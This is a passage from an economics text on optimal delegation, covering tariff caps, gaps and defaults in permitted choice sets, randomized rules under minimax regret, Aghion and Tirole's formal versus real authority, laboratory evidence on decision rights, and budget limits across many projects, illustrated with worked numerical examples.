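In the model, the principal is the group of governments that signs the agreement, and it wants to maximize its members' joint welfare. The agent is the government of an importing country. Only this government can observe the state, which is the political pressure it faces from domestic industries that compete with imports. When the pressure is strong, even the group would accept a higher tariff, because joint welfare includes the importing government's political concerns. But the importing government always wants a higher tariff than the group would choose, because it ignores the harm to foreign exporters, and the difference between the two tariffs is the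 bias.

A trade agreement that fixed the exact tariff would prevent governments from responding to changes in political pressure, while an agreement without limits would let them ignore the harm to foreign exporters. Amador and Bagwell gave conditions under which a tariff cap is the best agreement, both when markets are perfectly competitive and when each firm sells its own variety of a product.

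Governments often charge less than the bound rate, and trade economists call the difference binding overhang. Chile, for example, bound most of its tariffs at 25 percent but has charged a flat 6 percent on nearly all goods since 2003. In the model, even a government that wants higher tariffs than its trading partners would like charges the maximum only when the pressure at home is strong. With uniform states and a bias of 0.1, the tariff is below the bound rate 80 percent of the time.

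The model explains why overhang exists better than it explains a case like Chile's. If a government's preferred tariff rises and falls with domestic pressure, its actual tariff should sometimes reach the cap and should vary when it is below the cap. Chile's flat rate stayed 19 percentage points below its bound rate for two decades, which fits neither expectation. Chile may have faced little pressure for protection over that time, or its negotiators may have secured a bound rate higher than the optimal cap in the model.

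## When the permitted range should have a gap or a default

If the manager's preferred size falls in a gap in the permitted set, the manager has to round up or down. In the running example, rounding only adds error. But it can help if it usually moves the choice toward what headquarters wants.

### Managers who respond too little

Until now the manager has wanted 0.1 more than headquarters in every state. Some managers instead avoid extremes. Suppose headquarters still wants θ, but the manager wants

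0.4 + 0.2θ.

This manager spends too much in a poor market and too little in a good one, and agrees with headquarters only in state 0.5. Given full discretion, the manager chooses a project between 0.4 and 0.6, and headquarters loses 0.053 on average, compared with 0.083 if the project were fixed at 0.5.

Now suppose headquarters permits only two sizes, 0.25 and 0.75. The manager picks 0.25 when the size it prefers is below 0.5, which happens exactly when θ is below 0.5. The average loss falls to 0.021.

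| State θ | Manager's preferred size | Size built from the two options | Loss with full discretion | Loss with two options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.160 | 0.063 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.058 | 0.003 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.023 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.102 | 0.023 |

Limiting the manager to 0.25 and 0.75 increases the loss near the middle, where the manager's own choice was almost right, and reduces it everywhere else. Also permitting 0.5 as a compromise would undo the gain, because the manager's preferred size is always closer to 0.5 than to 0.25 or 0.75. The manager would build 0.5 in every state, and the loss would return to 0.083.

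More generally, let the manager's preferred size equal 0.5 in state 0.5 and change k times as fast as θ. The expected loss is then (1 − k)²/12 under full discretion and 1/48 under the two options for any positive k. When k is below one-half, the two options are better than full discretion and every other fixed set. When k is between one-half and 1, full discretion is best. This fits Melumad and Shibano's finding that the best rule jumps when the parties disagree enough. In Alonso and Matouschek's more general model, gaps can also help when the agent's preferred action responds too little to the state.

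A manager who overreacts needs a floor and a cap instead. If the manager's preferred size changes twice as fast as θ, full discretion leads to a loss of 0.083, which is no better than ignoring the manager. A floor of 0.17 and a cap of 0.83 reduce the loss to 0.009.

Gaps have another use, which Ball and Gao (2024) study: they can motivate an agent to find out the state in the first place.

### When only a few sizes can be right

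The manager's information may be coarser than the running example assumes. Suppose the right size is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, each equally likely, and the bias is again 0.1. Headquarters can limit the manager to those six sizes. When the right size is 0.2, the manager wants 0.3, midway between two permitted sizes, and by the usual convention for ties builds 0.2. Headquarters loses nothing, whereas even the best cap in the running example left a loss of 0.0087. Anesi and Seidmann show that permitting only the sizes that could be right works whenever the bias is at most half the distance between neighboring sizes.

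The menu is a poor choice if headquarters is wrong about the states. If every size between 0 and 1 could be right, a manager facing the same six options would always round up. Headquarters would then lose 0.0133, more than the 0.01 it loses under full discretion.

When the bias is larger, headquarters has to adjust the menu. The table, calculated from Anesi and Seidmann's formulas, shows the best menu when the right size is equally likely to be 0, 0.5 or 1.

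| Bias b | Permitted sizes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.25 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.03, 0.57, 1.03 | 0.002 |
| 0.4 | 0.10, 0.70, 1.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.6 | 0.30, 0.90 | 0.087 |
| above 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.167 |

When the bias rises from 0.3 to 0.4, all three project sizes go up and none disappears. As with two states, this is because a larger project must not tempt the manager in a lower state. The menu loses an option only when the bias passes a threshold, which in this example is 0.5 or 0.75.

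At biases of 0.3 and 0.4, the largest permitted project is bigger than headquarters would want in any state. Anesi and Seidmann suggest that universities may use tenure this way, offering strong candidates overly generous terms so that a dean will be willing to dismiss weak ones. Their example of a forbidden compromise is a manslaughter verdict from a jury that is unsure whether the defendant committed murder. To prevent this, judges tell juries to convict on a lesser charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offense.

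A gap can also help when the right sizes merely cluster around certain values. In *Random Cap*, Jia (2026) considers two equally likely states, 0.5 and 1 in the notation used here, with a bias of 0.1. Permitting only those two sizes removes the loss, while the best cap leaves a loss of 0.005. Jia then spreads some probability smoothly over the range from 0 to 1. As long as enough of the probability stays near 0.5 and 1, permitting only those two sizes is still better than any cap.

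### When headquarters cannot say how likely the states are

All these calculations need probabilities, and a firm entering an unfamiliar market may have no sensible ones to use. He and his colleagues suppose that headquarters knows the bias but knows only that the state lies between 0 and 1. Headquarters judges a rule by its regret, the loss beyond what it would have suffered with full information. In this model it would lose nothing with full information, so regret equals loss. It chooses the rule whose largest regret in any state is smallest, a criterion called minimax regret.

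By this criterion, no fixed permitted set improves on both full discretion and no discretion. Suppose the manager's choice varies with the state. If the set includes any size x between b and 1 + b, then in state x − b the manager wants x and builds it, and headquarters loses b², as it does under full discretion. If the set has no size in that range, the manager sometimes builds something above 1 + b, and headquarters loses more. Headquarters can therefore get a worst-case loss below b² only by fixing the size. The safest fixed size is 0.5, with which headquarters loses at most 1/4, in states 0 and 1. Headquarters should therefore give full discretion if the bias is below 0.5 and none if it is above. In the running example, the cap of 0.9 has a worst-case loss of 0.01, the same as no cap.

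Headquarters can reduce its worst-case loss by choosing the permitted set at random. In He and colleagues' example, the manager's bias is 0.5, and full discretion and a fixed project both have a worst-case loss of 1/4. Headquarters instead fixes the project's size at 0.25 with probability 1/3, and otherwise lets the manager build any size from 0.5 to 1.

| State θ | Loss if the size is fixed at 0.25 | Loss if the manager chooses from 0.5 to 1 | Expected loss |
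|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 0.5 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 9/16 | 0 | 3/16 |

The expected loss never exceeds 3/16 (0.1875) because the two sets produce large losses in different states. The best random rule lowers this bound to about 0.1665. Under that rule, headquarters always permits a default size of 0.408 and never permits anything between 0.408 and 0.592. With some probability, it also permits a range above this gap, with a randomly drawn floor and ceiling.

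The default and the gap both come from state 0, the lowest state. Headquarters uses risk in place of a payment, so a manager who wants a larger project on average must accept a less predictable one. Managers don't need to be discouraged from reporting the lowest state, so risk there would be wasteful. The manager should therefore build the same size in state 0 whatever headquarters draws. This default size is 0.408, but the manager would prefer 0.5, so headquarters has to forbid every size closer to 0.5 than the default is, which means everything between 0.408 and 0.592.

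In higher states the manager wants a larger project and becomes willing to choose a size above the gap. If the floor is 0.8, the manager leaves the default at state 0.104, where its preferred size passes 0.604, the midpoint between 0.408 and 0.8. With a higher floor, the manager switches at a higher state. Averaged over all the draws, the project size rises from 0.408 in state 0 to 0.75 in state 0.5, and then stops rising. The expected loss is 0.1665 in every state up to 0.5 and again in state 1, and lower in between.

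For any bias below 1, He and colleagues find that the default is

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)),

the gap runs from a₀ to 2b − a₀, and the worst-case expected loss is a₀².

| Bias b | Default | Top of the gap | Worst-case loss, best fixed set | Worst-case loss, best random rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.3 | 0.285 | 0.315 | 0.0900 | 0.0815 |
| 0.5 | 0.408 | 0.592 | 0.2500 | 0.1665 |
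| 0.7 | 0.472 | 0.928 | 0.2500 | 0.2228 |

At a bias of 0.1, randomizing lowers the worst-case loss by only about 0.01 percent, and the gap is too narrow to matter. Randomizing is worth considering only when the conflict of interest is large.

To prove that no rule does better, He and colleagues find the probabilities that would hurt headquarters most. For a bias of 0.5, these put 18 percent on state 0 and 30 percent on state 1, and spread the rest over states below 0.5. For any cutoff θ below 0.5, the states above θ then average θ + 0.5, which is what the manager wants at θ. This is the condition for the best cap, and every cap from 0.5 to 1 meets it, so headquarters gains nothing by moving the cap within that range. No other rule gets the loss below 0.1665 either.

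### What a little more knowledge changes

The gap can disappear if headquarters knows the average state. Jia shows that when this average is above the bias, the best rule is a cap drawn at random, with no gap below it. With an average of 0.5 and a bias of 0.25, half of the time headquarters sets the cap at 1. About 7 percent of the time it sets the cap at 0.5, and otherwise it picks a value in between. The worst-case loss is 0.054, compared with 0.0625 for the best fixed cap. Jia cites a 2023 result by Hu and Li that the best fixed set is also an interval when the average is known.

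A high average limits how likely the low states, which call for a default, can be. When the average is below the bias, random caps are no longer best. A headquarters that knows nothing must guard against the least favorable average, which is 0.408 by Jia's formula when the bias is 0.5.

Uncertainty about the agent's preferences does not by itself justify a gap. In *Robust Delegation*, Alonso, Gan and Hu found that when actions lie on a single scale, an interval is always the best fixed set for a principal who is uncertain about both the state and the agent's preferences. This is consistent with He and colleagues' result for fixed sets, because full discretion and a single fixed action are both intervals.

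*Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) considers managers who respond too little to the state. For the manager who wants 0.4 + 0.2θ, its formula gives a worst-case loss of 0.049, compared with 0.0625 when headquarters permits only 0.25 and 0.75. Headquarters should randomize even in state 0.5, where both parties want 0.5, for example by choosing 0.28 or 0.72 with equal probability. A guaranteed 0.5 would be too attractive to the manager in other states, as it was when headquarters added 0.5 to the two permitted options.

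### Whether a firm could use a random rule

He and colleagues show that headquarters can run their rule as an approval process. Headquarters draws the floor and announces it, and the manager then keeps the default or applies for more. Headquarters approves applications with a fixed probability, and a manager whose application is approved can choose any size in the range drawn.

The manager must see the floor before deciding whether to apply. Otherwise, the manager would compare the default with the average of all possible ranges and apply in the wrong states. The ceiling and the result of the approval lottery can stay secret because neither affects whether applying is worthwhile.

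However, the guarantee requires the state to be independent of the draw, so the manager must not be able to foresee the draws when deciding which project to bring forward, or when. McGovern and colleagues build this into their model by having headquarters commit to its rule at the same time as an imaginary opponent commits to the probabilities of the states. A manager who can hold a project back until headquarters draws a generous range effectively has that range every time. In the example with two sets, this would raise the worst-case loss from 3/16 back to 1/4.

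The rule also requires more commitment than a cap. Headquarters has no reason to overrule a manager who reaches the best cap, but here it must reject some applications by lot, even though an application is evidence that the market warrants a larger project. It must also accept bad draws. In the example with two sets, it will sometimes fix the size at 0.25 when the right size is 1, for a loss of 9/16. That is more than twice the largest possible loss from simply building 0.5. Managers also need some way to check the lottery, since a single rejection looks the same whether or not headquarters drew fairly.

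A rule that protects against the worst state can lead to larger losses in ordinary ones. If the states are uniformly distributed and the bias is 0.5, the best random rule loses 0.146 on average, while a fixed project of 0.5 loses 0.083.

Jia acknowledges that lotteries over legal caps are uncommon, but notes that banks have randomized credit line increases in large field experiments. Jia adds that a lender could assign different terms to comparable loans instead of holding a lottery for each one. A firm could likewise assign different caps to similar divisions, but if it had many of them, it would soon learn how often each state occurs and would then have less need for a rule that ignores probabilities.

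He and colleagues see a parallel in stage-gate reviews, in which a project must clear a hurdle before the firm commits much more money. They also suggest that their rule could explain why capital spending clusters at very low and fairly high levels. Neither is strong evidence that firms use such a rule, because stage-gate reviewers are supposed to judge a project on its merits and the costs of adjusting capital can also make investment lumpy. Without a lottery, a default and a gap would not provide the guarantee. If headquarters always permitted 0.408 and anything from 0.592 to 1, a manager with a bias of 0.5 would build 0.6 in state 0.1, and headquarters would lose 1/4, just as it would under full discretion.

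## Keeping the agent informed: formal and real authority

So far we have assumed that the manager knows the right project from the start. Most managers have to look for it, and how hard they look depends on whether headquarters will let them act on what they find.

Aghion and Tirole (1997) model this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Headquarters may have the right to reject a manager's proposals but still approve every one because it knows too little to choose anything better.

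### When both sides have to search

Headquarters and the manager can carry out one of several projects or do nothing. The projects look alike at first, and some are so bad that doing nothing is better than picking at random. Nobody can describe the projects in advance, so headquarters cannot specify a permitted set and can only choose who has the right to make the final decision.

Headquarters gets V from its own favorite project and, on average, αV from the manager's favorite. The manager gets v from their own favorite and, on average, βv from headquarters' favorite. Both α and β are above 0 and at most 1, and they measure congruence, or how much each side benefits from the other's choice.

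Both sides search at the same time. Headquarters learns what all the projects are worth with probability E, at a cost of G(E), and the manager does so with probability e, at a cost of g(e). The side without formal authority then makes a recommendation, and the other side decides.

Suppose headquarters keeps formal authority. If its search succeeds, it picks its own favorite, whatever the manager recommends. If only the manager's search succeeds, headquarters approves the manager's proposal, since αV is better than nothing. The payoffs are

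headquarters: EV + (1 − E)eαV − G(E)

manager: Eβv + (1 − E)ev − g(e).

Each side searches until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in:

(1 − αe)V = G′(E) and (1 − E)v = g′(e).

Headquarters searches less when it expects a useful proposal from the manager. The manager searches less when headquarters is likely to know the answer, because the manager's findings then make no difference.

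If headquarters delegates formal authority, the manager picks its own favorite whenever it is informed, and follows headquarters' suggestion if only headquarters is informed. The payoffs become

headquarters: eαV + (1 − e)EV − G(E)

manager: ev + (1 − e)Eβv − g(e),

and the conditions for the best efforts become

(1 − e)V = G′(E) and (1 − βE)v = g′(e).

The manager now searches harder because headquarters cannot overrule it, and headquarters searches less.

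For example, suppose V and v are both 0.8, α and β are equal, and a search that succeeds with probability x costs x²/2.

| Congruence | Who has formal authority | Headquarters' search | Manager's search | Headquarters' benefit from the project | Its search cost | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Headquarters | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.592 | 0.249 | 0.343 |
| 0.5 | Manager | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.338 | 0.028 | 0.310 |
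| 0.6 | Headquarters | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.581 | 0.228 | 0.353 |
| 0.6 | Manager | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.392 | 0.034 | 0.358 |

At a congruence of 0.5, delegation triples the manager's effort, but headquarters still does better to keep authority. The two options are equally good at about 0.585, and delegation is slightly better at 0.6. In this example, delegation does not make it more likely that somebody finds a good project. At a congruence of 0.5, the probability is 78 percent either way, because the manager's extra effort only replaces headquarters' effort. Headquarters gains from delegating because it searches less, but it gets the manager's favorite project more often than its own.

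Suppose instead that headquarters knows the best project with a fixed probability E, from experience, without searching. If E is at least α, headquarters should keep authority, since under delegation it would prefer that the manager learn nothing and take its advice. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect firms to keep decisions about their core business at headquarters and delegate those about unfamiliar businesses.

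Formal authority also affects what the manager tells headquarters beforehand. Suppose the manager has early information that would make headquarters' search easier. A manager with formal authority gains by sharing it, because headquarters' advice is useful when the manager's search fails. A manager without formal authority gets βv if headquarters is informed and ev on average if it is not, so the manager shares the information only if β is greater than e. In the example, the manager would withhold it if β were below about 0.18.

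Aghion and Tirole's result that more scrutiny can discourage effort concerns decisions where someone first has to discover the right action. When everybody knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing, as with embezzlement, closer checking improves behavior.

### How an approver loses real authority

An approver with too much to review becomes less informed about each proposal. Suppose headquarters has formal authority over several managers like the one in the example, each with a congruence of 0.5. It divides its attention equally among them, and its search cost depends on its total effort.

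| Number of managers | Chance that headquarters is informed about each project | Each manager's search | Proposals that headquarters approves without knowing better | Headquarters' payoff per manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 29% | 0.343 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 71% | 0.310 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 90% | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 95% | 0.316 |

With ten managers, headquarters still has the right to reject every proposal, but it approves 95 percent of them without knowing whether a better project exists. The same arithmetic applies to anyone who must approve many requests, including a person overseeing an AI executor.

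Headquarters loses little from nominal approval here because the managers search harder when they are unlikely to be overruled, and half of the benefit goes to headquarters. If congruence is 0.1 instead, increasing the number of managers from one to ten cuts headquarters' payoff per manager from 0.323 to 0.087.

Headquarters should therefore focus its attention on the managers with whom it disagrees most. If it reviews two managers whose congruence is 0.1, it gets 0.184 from each, compared with 0.064 if it approves everything they propose. If their congruence is 0.5, reviewing them lowers its payoff from 0.320 to 0.310, because they search less. Requiring approval for every project spreads attention over both kinds of manager.

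Aghion and Tirole show that some overload is useful. A profit-maximizing firm will always hire so many managers that the last one would reduce profit if the managers' effort stayed the same. The extra managers keep headquarters busy, so it interferes less, which encourages managers to search. A promise to interfere less would not have the same effect, because managers would expect a headquarters with time to spare to interfere anyway.

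Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose headquarters investigates only after it receives a proposal, and the product earns nothing until headquarters approves it. Congruence is 0.5, and an investigation takes five months on average to uncover the facts, with the same chance of success each month. If headquarters does not discount future profits, it should keep investigating only while the product has more than five months of useful life left. It will investigate for up to seven months if the product becomes obsolete in a year, and for at most one month if the product becomes obsolete in six months. If the product has a life of five months or less, headquarters should approve it at once.

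Lenient rules can also give the manager real authority. A firm might let managers start projects without approval and reserve the right to stop the projects later at some cost. Headquarters will then intervene only when the gain from switching to a better project exceeds the cost of reversing course. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. It lies between keeping authority and giving it up, both in how much it encourages the manager and in how much control headquarters loses.

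Reputation can have a similar effect, as with the promises of discretion discussed earlier. A patient headquarters can become known for overruling only proposals that would cause it a loss and approving the rest, even when it knows of a better option.

Having several superiors can help or hurt the manager. If two equal partners share headquarters' profit in the example, each has less reason to investigate and hopes the other will do it. The chance that at least one is informed falls from 0.71 to 0.41, and the manager's search rises from 0.24 to 0.47. But superiors with different aims may each investigate and veto more, or the manager may be able to exploit their differences.

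Good performance pay also increases the manager's real authority, because a manager with a stake in the profit needs less supervision. Aghion and Tirole use this to explain why General Electric's head office in the 1980s mostly left its mature businesses alone, under strict budgets and bonuses, but was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where performance was harder to measure.

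### Limits that encourage learning

If headquarters can specify project sizes in advance, it can choose the permitted set to make learning worthwhile for the manager. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay 2005) studies an unbiased manager who, once informed, wants the same project as headquarters. But the manager alone has to put in the effort to learn the facts, and ignores what the information is worth to headquarters, so it searches too little.

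Szalay's example has three states and three actions. In terms of projects, the right size is small with probability 3/8, medium with probability 1/4 and large with probability 3/8. Each side loses nothing if the chosen size is right, 4 if it is one step off and 16 if it is two steps off. A manager who has not investigated picks the medium project and expects to lose 3. A manager who knows the right size loses nothing, so the manager will investigate if doing so costs less than 3.

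Now suppose headquarters forbids the medium project. An uninformed manager has to guess between small and large, and expects to lose 7. An informed manager loses 4 when the right size is medium and nothing otherwise, or 1 on average. The manager will therefore investigate at any cost up to 6. For costs between 3 and 6, the manager investigates only because of the ban, and headquarters' own expected loss falls from 3 to 1. If headquarters must compensate the manager for its net loss from the ban, the ban is worthwhile only for costs between 3 and 4.

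The same reasoning works when the right size is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An uninformed, unbiased manager would build 0.5. If headquarters forbids everything between 0.4 and 0.6, the uninformed manager must build 0.4 or 0.6, which adds 0.01 to its expected loss. The gap adds only 0.0007 to an informed manager's expected loss, because the right size is seldom in the gap and, when it is, it is usually close to an edge. The manager's gain from learning the right size therefore rises from 0.083 to 0.093.

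Szalay proved that, in this setting, the best permitted set leaves out at most one range, centered on what the manager would choose without investigating. The best width for that range depends on the distribution of states. For one set of search costs, the range covers about 4.5 percent of the possible sizes when all states are equally likely, and about 17 percent when nearly all of the probability is at the two extremes.

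A gap is most useful when the manager cares moderately about getting the decision right. A manager who hardly cares will not respond to it, and one who cares a great deal will investigate anyway. Szalay's main illustration is a judge sitting without a jury, who may only convict or acquit. Having no compromise available gives the judge a reason to study the evidence.

Ball and Gao combined this problem with the usual bias. In the running example, a manager who has learned nothing would build 0.6, which is 0.1 above the average state. If the bias is small enough, the best permitted set excludes sizes near 0.6 and also has a cap. The cap is higher than it would be for a manager who was already informed, because a manager who can act on good news has more reason to look for it.

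Suppose headquarters forbids sizes between 0.5 and 0.7. The uninformed manager is indifferent between the two ends of the gap and, by the usual convention, builds 0.5, which is what headquarters would choose without information. The gap reduces headquarters' loss by 0.01 when the manager's search fails and raises it by only 0.0007 when the search succeeds. It also makes learning more valuable to the manager.

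With an unbiased manager, the gap would have to be around 0.5, so an uninformed manager would build something neither side wanted. A slightly biased manager can therefore be better for headquarters than an unbiased one, because headquarters can forbid the manager's favorite size without forbidding its own. Ball and Gao prove this for search costs in a certain range. In their main example the ideal bias is never more than about 0.045, so the result does not support choosing a strongly biased agent.

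For uniform states, a gap is always best if the bias is at most 0.25. With a larger bias, a plain cap may be better, because allowing projects above the gap gives the manager too much freedom. Ball and Gao also found cases where headquarters should permit an ordinary range plus one very large project, larger than the manager's ideal project in any state. The manager would choose it only after learning that the state was very high. Permitting it can be worthwhile when learning is very costly.

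The manager's effort can also change the state itself. In *Delegation with Endogenous States* (Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon, 2024), a manager opens a branch, works to attract customers and then decides how many employees to hire. Both the manager and the chief executive want the staff to match the number of customers, but only the manager bears the burden of attracting them. The best limit on the manager's discretion depends on how effort affects the possible states.

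| Effect of effort | Example | Best limit |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the possible states | Attracting customers to a branch | Floor |
| Lowers them | The mirror image of the first case | Cap |
| Narrows their range | Recruiting a team with a balanced mix of skills | Floor and cap |
| Widens their range | Developing a new project instead of adapting an old one | Gap |

In one of their examples, the number of customers is uniform between e and 1 + e, where e is the manager's effort, and effort costs e²/4. To get an effort of 0.5, the chief executive should require a staff of at least 1. The number of customers is then between 0.5 and 1.5, so the branch has too many employees half of the time. A manager who made no effort would have between 0 and 1 customers and would always have too many employees. To get an effort of 2, the chief executive has to set the minimum staff at the top of the possible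 range, which leaves the manager no discretion.

A floor or a gap in the manager's permitted choices can be right when the purpose is to get the manager to gather information, even though in the running example a floor was useless against the upward-biased manager and a gap only added error. Headquarters therefore needs to know whether it is limiting the manager because it disagrees with the manager's choices or because the manager gathers too little information before choosing.

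These limits are harder to maintain than the best cap for an informed manager, because both sides sometimes want to break them. If an unbiased manager searches and finds nothing, both would like to build 0.5. If a branch attracts few customers, both would like a smaller staff. But if the manager expects headquarters to make an exception, the limit no longer encourages effort. Szalay restricts the argument to cases where the principal cannot reconsider, for instance because the limit is part of the law or because breaking it would damage the principal's reputation.

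### What people do with authority in the laboratory

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, tested Aghion and Tirole's model on 504 participants, mostly students in Zurich. In the main experiment, a principal and an agent saw 36 cards on a screen. One card lay face up and paid each of them 10 points. The 35 face-down cards were the principal's favorite, the agent's favorite and 33 that paid nothing. Each player's favorite card paid that player 40 points and the other player either 20 or 35.

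The principal first decided whether to keep the right to choose a card or give that right to the agent. Both players then chose how hard to search. Each player's effort was the probability of learning where all the cards were, and higher effort cost more. The player without the decision right could recommend a card. Participants played ten rounds and knew they would get a new randomly chosen partner in each.

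| Principal's points from the agent's favorite | Agent's points from the principal's favorite | Predicted delegation | Actual delegation | Principal's average earnings after keeping authority | After delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 0% | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | 100% | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | 100% | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

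Principals delegated more often when delegating was more profitable, as the model predicts, but they still kept authority in most of those cases. In the last row, principals who delegated earned about 45 percent more than those who did not, and their agents earned more too.

Pessimism about the agents does not explain this. Fehr and colleagues asked principals how hard they expected agents to search, and used the answers to calculate what the principals who kept authority should have expected to earn by delegating. By this measure, 68 percent of the decisions to keep authority were mistakes in the third row of the table and 92 percent in the fourth. Inexperience was not the main reason either. In a version with 50 rounds and larger gains from delegating, principals delegated only 56.5 percent of the time in the last 25 rounds.

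The experiment also supports the account of nominal approval. Principals who kept authority but learned nothing from their search followed the agent's recommendation in 94 percent of cases, while informed principals always chose their own favorite.

Authority changed effort by more than the model predicts. Players with the decision right searched harder than was profitable, and those without it searched too little. Depending on the treatment, 30 to 50 percent of players without the right did not search at all, although a small effort cost almost nothing. A principal who keeps authority may therefore discourage the agent more than a calculation like the one for V = 0.8 suggests.

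Fehr and colleagues think that principals dislike being overruled. Principals who delegated and then saw an agent reject their informed recommendation were less likely to delegate in the next round than those who had learned nothing, even though the agent's choice paid them the same. They may have regretted giving up a decision they could have made well themselves.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured the preference for control more directly. Participants stated the lowest effort by the agent at which they would delegate the decision. At that effort, keeping the decision and delegating it should have been equally attractive. Participants later valued the same two sets of possible earnings as lotteries, with no decision attached. Most valued the delegation lottery more highly, so they had been willing to give up money to keep the decision.

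Ferreira, in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, found the same preference among participants in France and Japan. Of three possible motives, only a desire for self-reliance was significant, while desires for power and for independence from others were not.

If managers in firms behave the same way, they will tend to set limits on their own subordinates that are too tight and then spend too much time checking. A firm could have someone else set the limits, or make delegation the default and ask managers to give a reason for keeping a decision. The experiments support such measures only indirectly, because participants dealt with strangers over small sums. A principal who works with the same agent for years has more chance to learn that delegating is worthwhile.

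## Setting limits on several decisions at once

A cap on one project does not depend on what the manager spends on the others. Suppose the manager in the running example has to size projects in ten markets, and the right sizes are independent. With the best cap, 0.9, on every project, headquarters loses 0.0087 per project, the same as if there were only one.

Headquarters can do better by limiting the total for ten projects than by limiting each one, because it knows more about the ten together than about any one of them. The right size for a single project can be anywhere between 0 and 1, but the average of ten usually lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A manager who adds 0.1 to every project raises the average by 0.1, so headquarters can use a limit on the total to catch overspending that it would miss with a limit on each project.

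### Fixing the total

Suppose headquarters fixes the total K that the manager must spend on N projects and lets the manager divide it. The manager gains by moving money between projects until every project misses its preferred size by the same amount. It therefore builds

aᵢ = θᵢ + (K − Σθⱼ)/N.

Once the total is fixed, the manager and headquarters want to divide it in the same way, whatever the manager's bias b. If the total for two projects is 1 and the right sizes are 0.3 and 0.9, the manager builds 0.2 and 0.8. Frankel's *Aligned Delegation* (2011, published in 2014) explains this by expanding the squares. The manager's loss equals headquarters' loss, minus 2b times the total spent, plus an amount that the manager cannot affect. With the total fixed, the manager can reduce its own loss only by reducing headquarters' loss.

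The best total is N/2. Each project's size then differs from the right size by the gap between 0.5 and the average right size, so the expected loss per project is the variance of that average, (1/12)/N. With ten projects this is 0.0083, slightly less than the loss under separate caps. The formula assumes that the manager can choose any size, including a negative one. If three of four right sizes are 1 and the fourth is 0, the manager sets the fourth project's size to −0.25. Negative sizes are rare when there are many projects.

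A fixed total also makes the manager spend the whole sum when all the markets are poor. Since this manager always wants to overspend, headquarters can set a ceiling on the total instead. The manager then adds 0.1 to every project if the total stays within the ceiling, and otherwise cuts all of them equally to meet it. This is the single-cap problem with the average state in place of θ, so the same rule gives the best ceiling. For ten projects, it is about 5.4.

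| Number of projects | Loss per project, separate caps | Fixed total | Ceiling on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0087 | 0.0833 | 0.0087 |
| 2 | 0.0087 | 0.0417 | 0.0091 |
| 4 | 0.0087 | 0.0208 | 0.0084 |
| 10 | 0.0087 | 0.0083 | 0.0058 |
| 20 | 0.0087 | 0.0042 | 0.0037 |
| 50 | 0.0087 | 0.0017 | 0.0016 |

Fixing the total across projects works better than capping each project separately when there are at least ten projects, and setting a ceiling on the total works better when there are at least four. Frankel (2016), in *Delegating Multiple Decisions*, found that a ceiling on a weighted average of the actions can be exactly optimal when the agent's biases are constant. More generally, joint caps bring the principal close to its ideal payoff when there are many independent decisions.

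### When the bias does not cancel

If the manager favors some projects over others, the manager shifts money toward the favorites under a fixed total, and headquarters' loss per project rises by the variance of the biases. For example, if the manager is unbiased on half of the projects and has a bias of 0.2 on the rest, the loss per project rises by 0.01.

Headquarters can correct for the biases by weighting each project in the total in proportion to the manager's bias on it, but it has to know the biases to set the weights. The more the manager wants to inflate a project, the faster it then uses up the budget. The biases cancel again, and the combined loss on all the projects is 1/12, as before. In the example, the unbiased projects get a weight of zero, so the manager chooses their sizes freely and the fixed total applies only to the rest.

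Correlated states do more damage. In a boom, most of the markets warrant larger projects at the same time, and a fixed total prevents the manager from responding. If every pair of states has correlation ρ, the loss per project is

(1/12)[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ].

This never falls below ρ/12, however many projects there are, so a fixed total is worse than separate caps for any number of projects once the correlation exceeds about 0.10. Headquarters could reduce the problem by tying the total to something it can observe, such as industry sales.

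The formulas also assume that the manager sees every state before choosing any size. If the projects come up one at a time, the bias still cancels, but the manager has to guess how much the later projects will need. With two projects and a total of 1, Frankel's solution is to build 0.25 + θ₁/2 in the first market and spend the remainder in the second. The loss per project is 1/16, compared with 1/24 when the manager sees both states at the start. For N projects it is

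(1/12)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)/N.

A fixed total then beats separate caps only if there are at least 42 projects, rather than ten. Most budgets cover decisions that arrive over a year, so 42 is often the more relevant number.

### When headquarters does not know what the manager wants

A budget protects headquarters against a manager who wants more or less of everything, but it offers little protection against one who avoids extremes. The manager who wants 0.4 + 0.2θ would divide a budget for ten projects almost equally, and headquarters would lose 0.056 per project.

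Headquarters can instead ask the manager to rank the ten markets. It gives the best market a project of size 10/11, the next 9/11, and so on down to 1/11. Any manager who would rather put the larger of two projects in the better market will rank the markets honestly, whatever sizes the manager would have chosen. With N projects, the loss per project is 1/(6(N + 1)), or 0.015 for ten. This is almost twice the loss from a fixed total when the bias is constant, but it stays the same for the manager who avoids extremes. A school uses a similar rule when it tells teachers to give the top 10 percent of a class an A, instead of requiring only a certain average grade.

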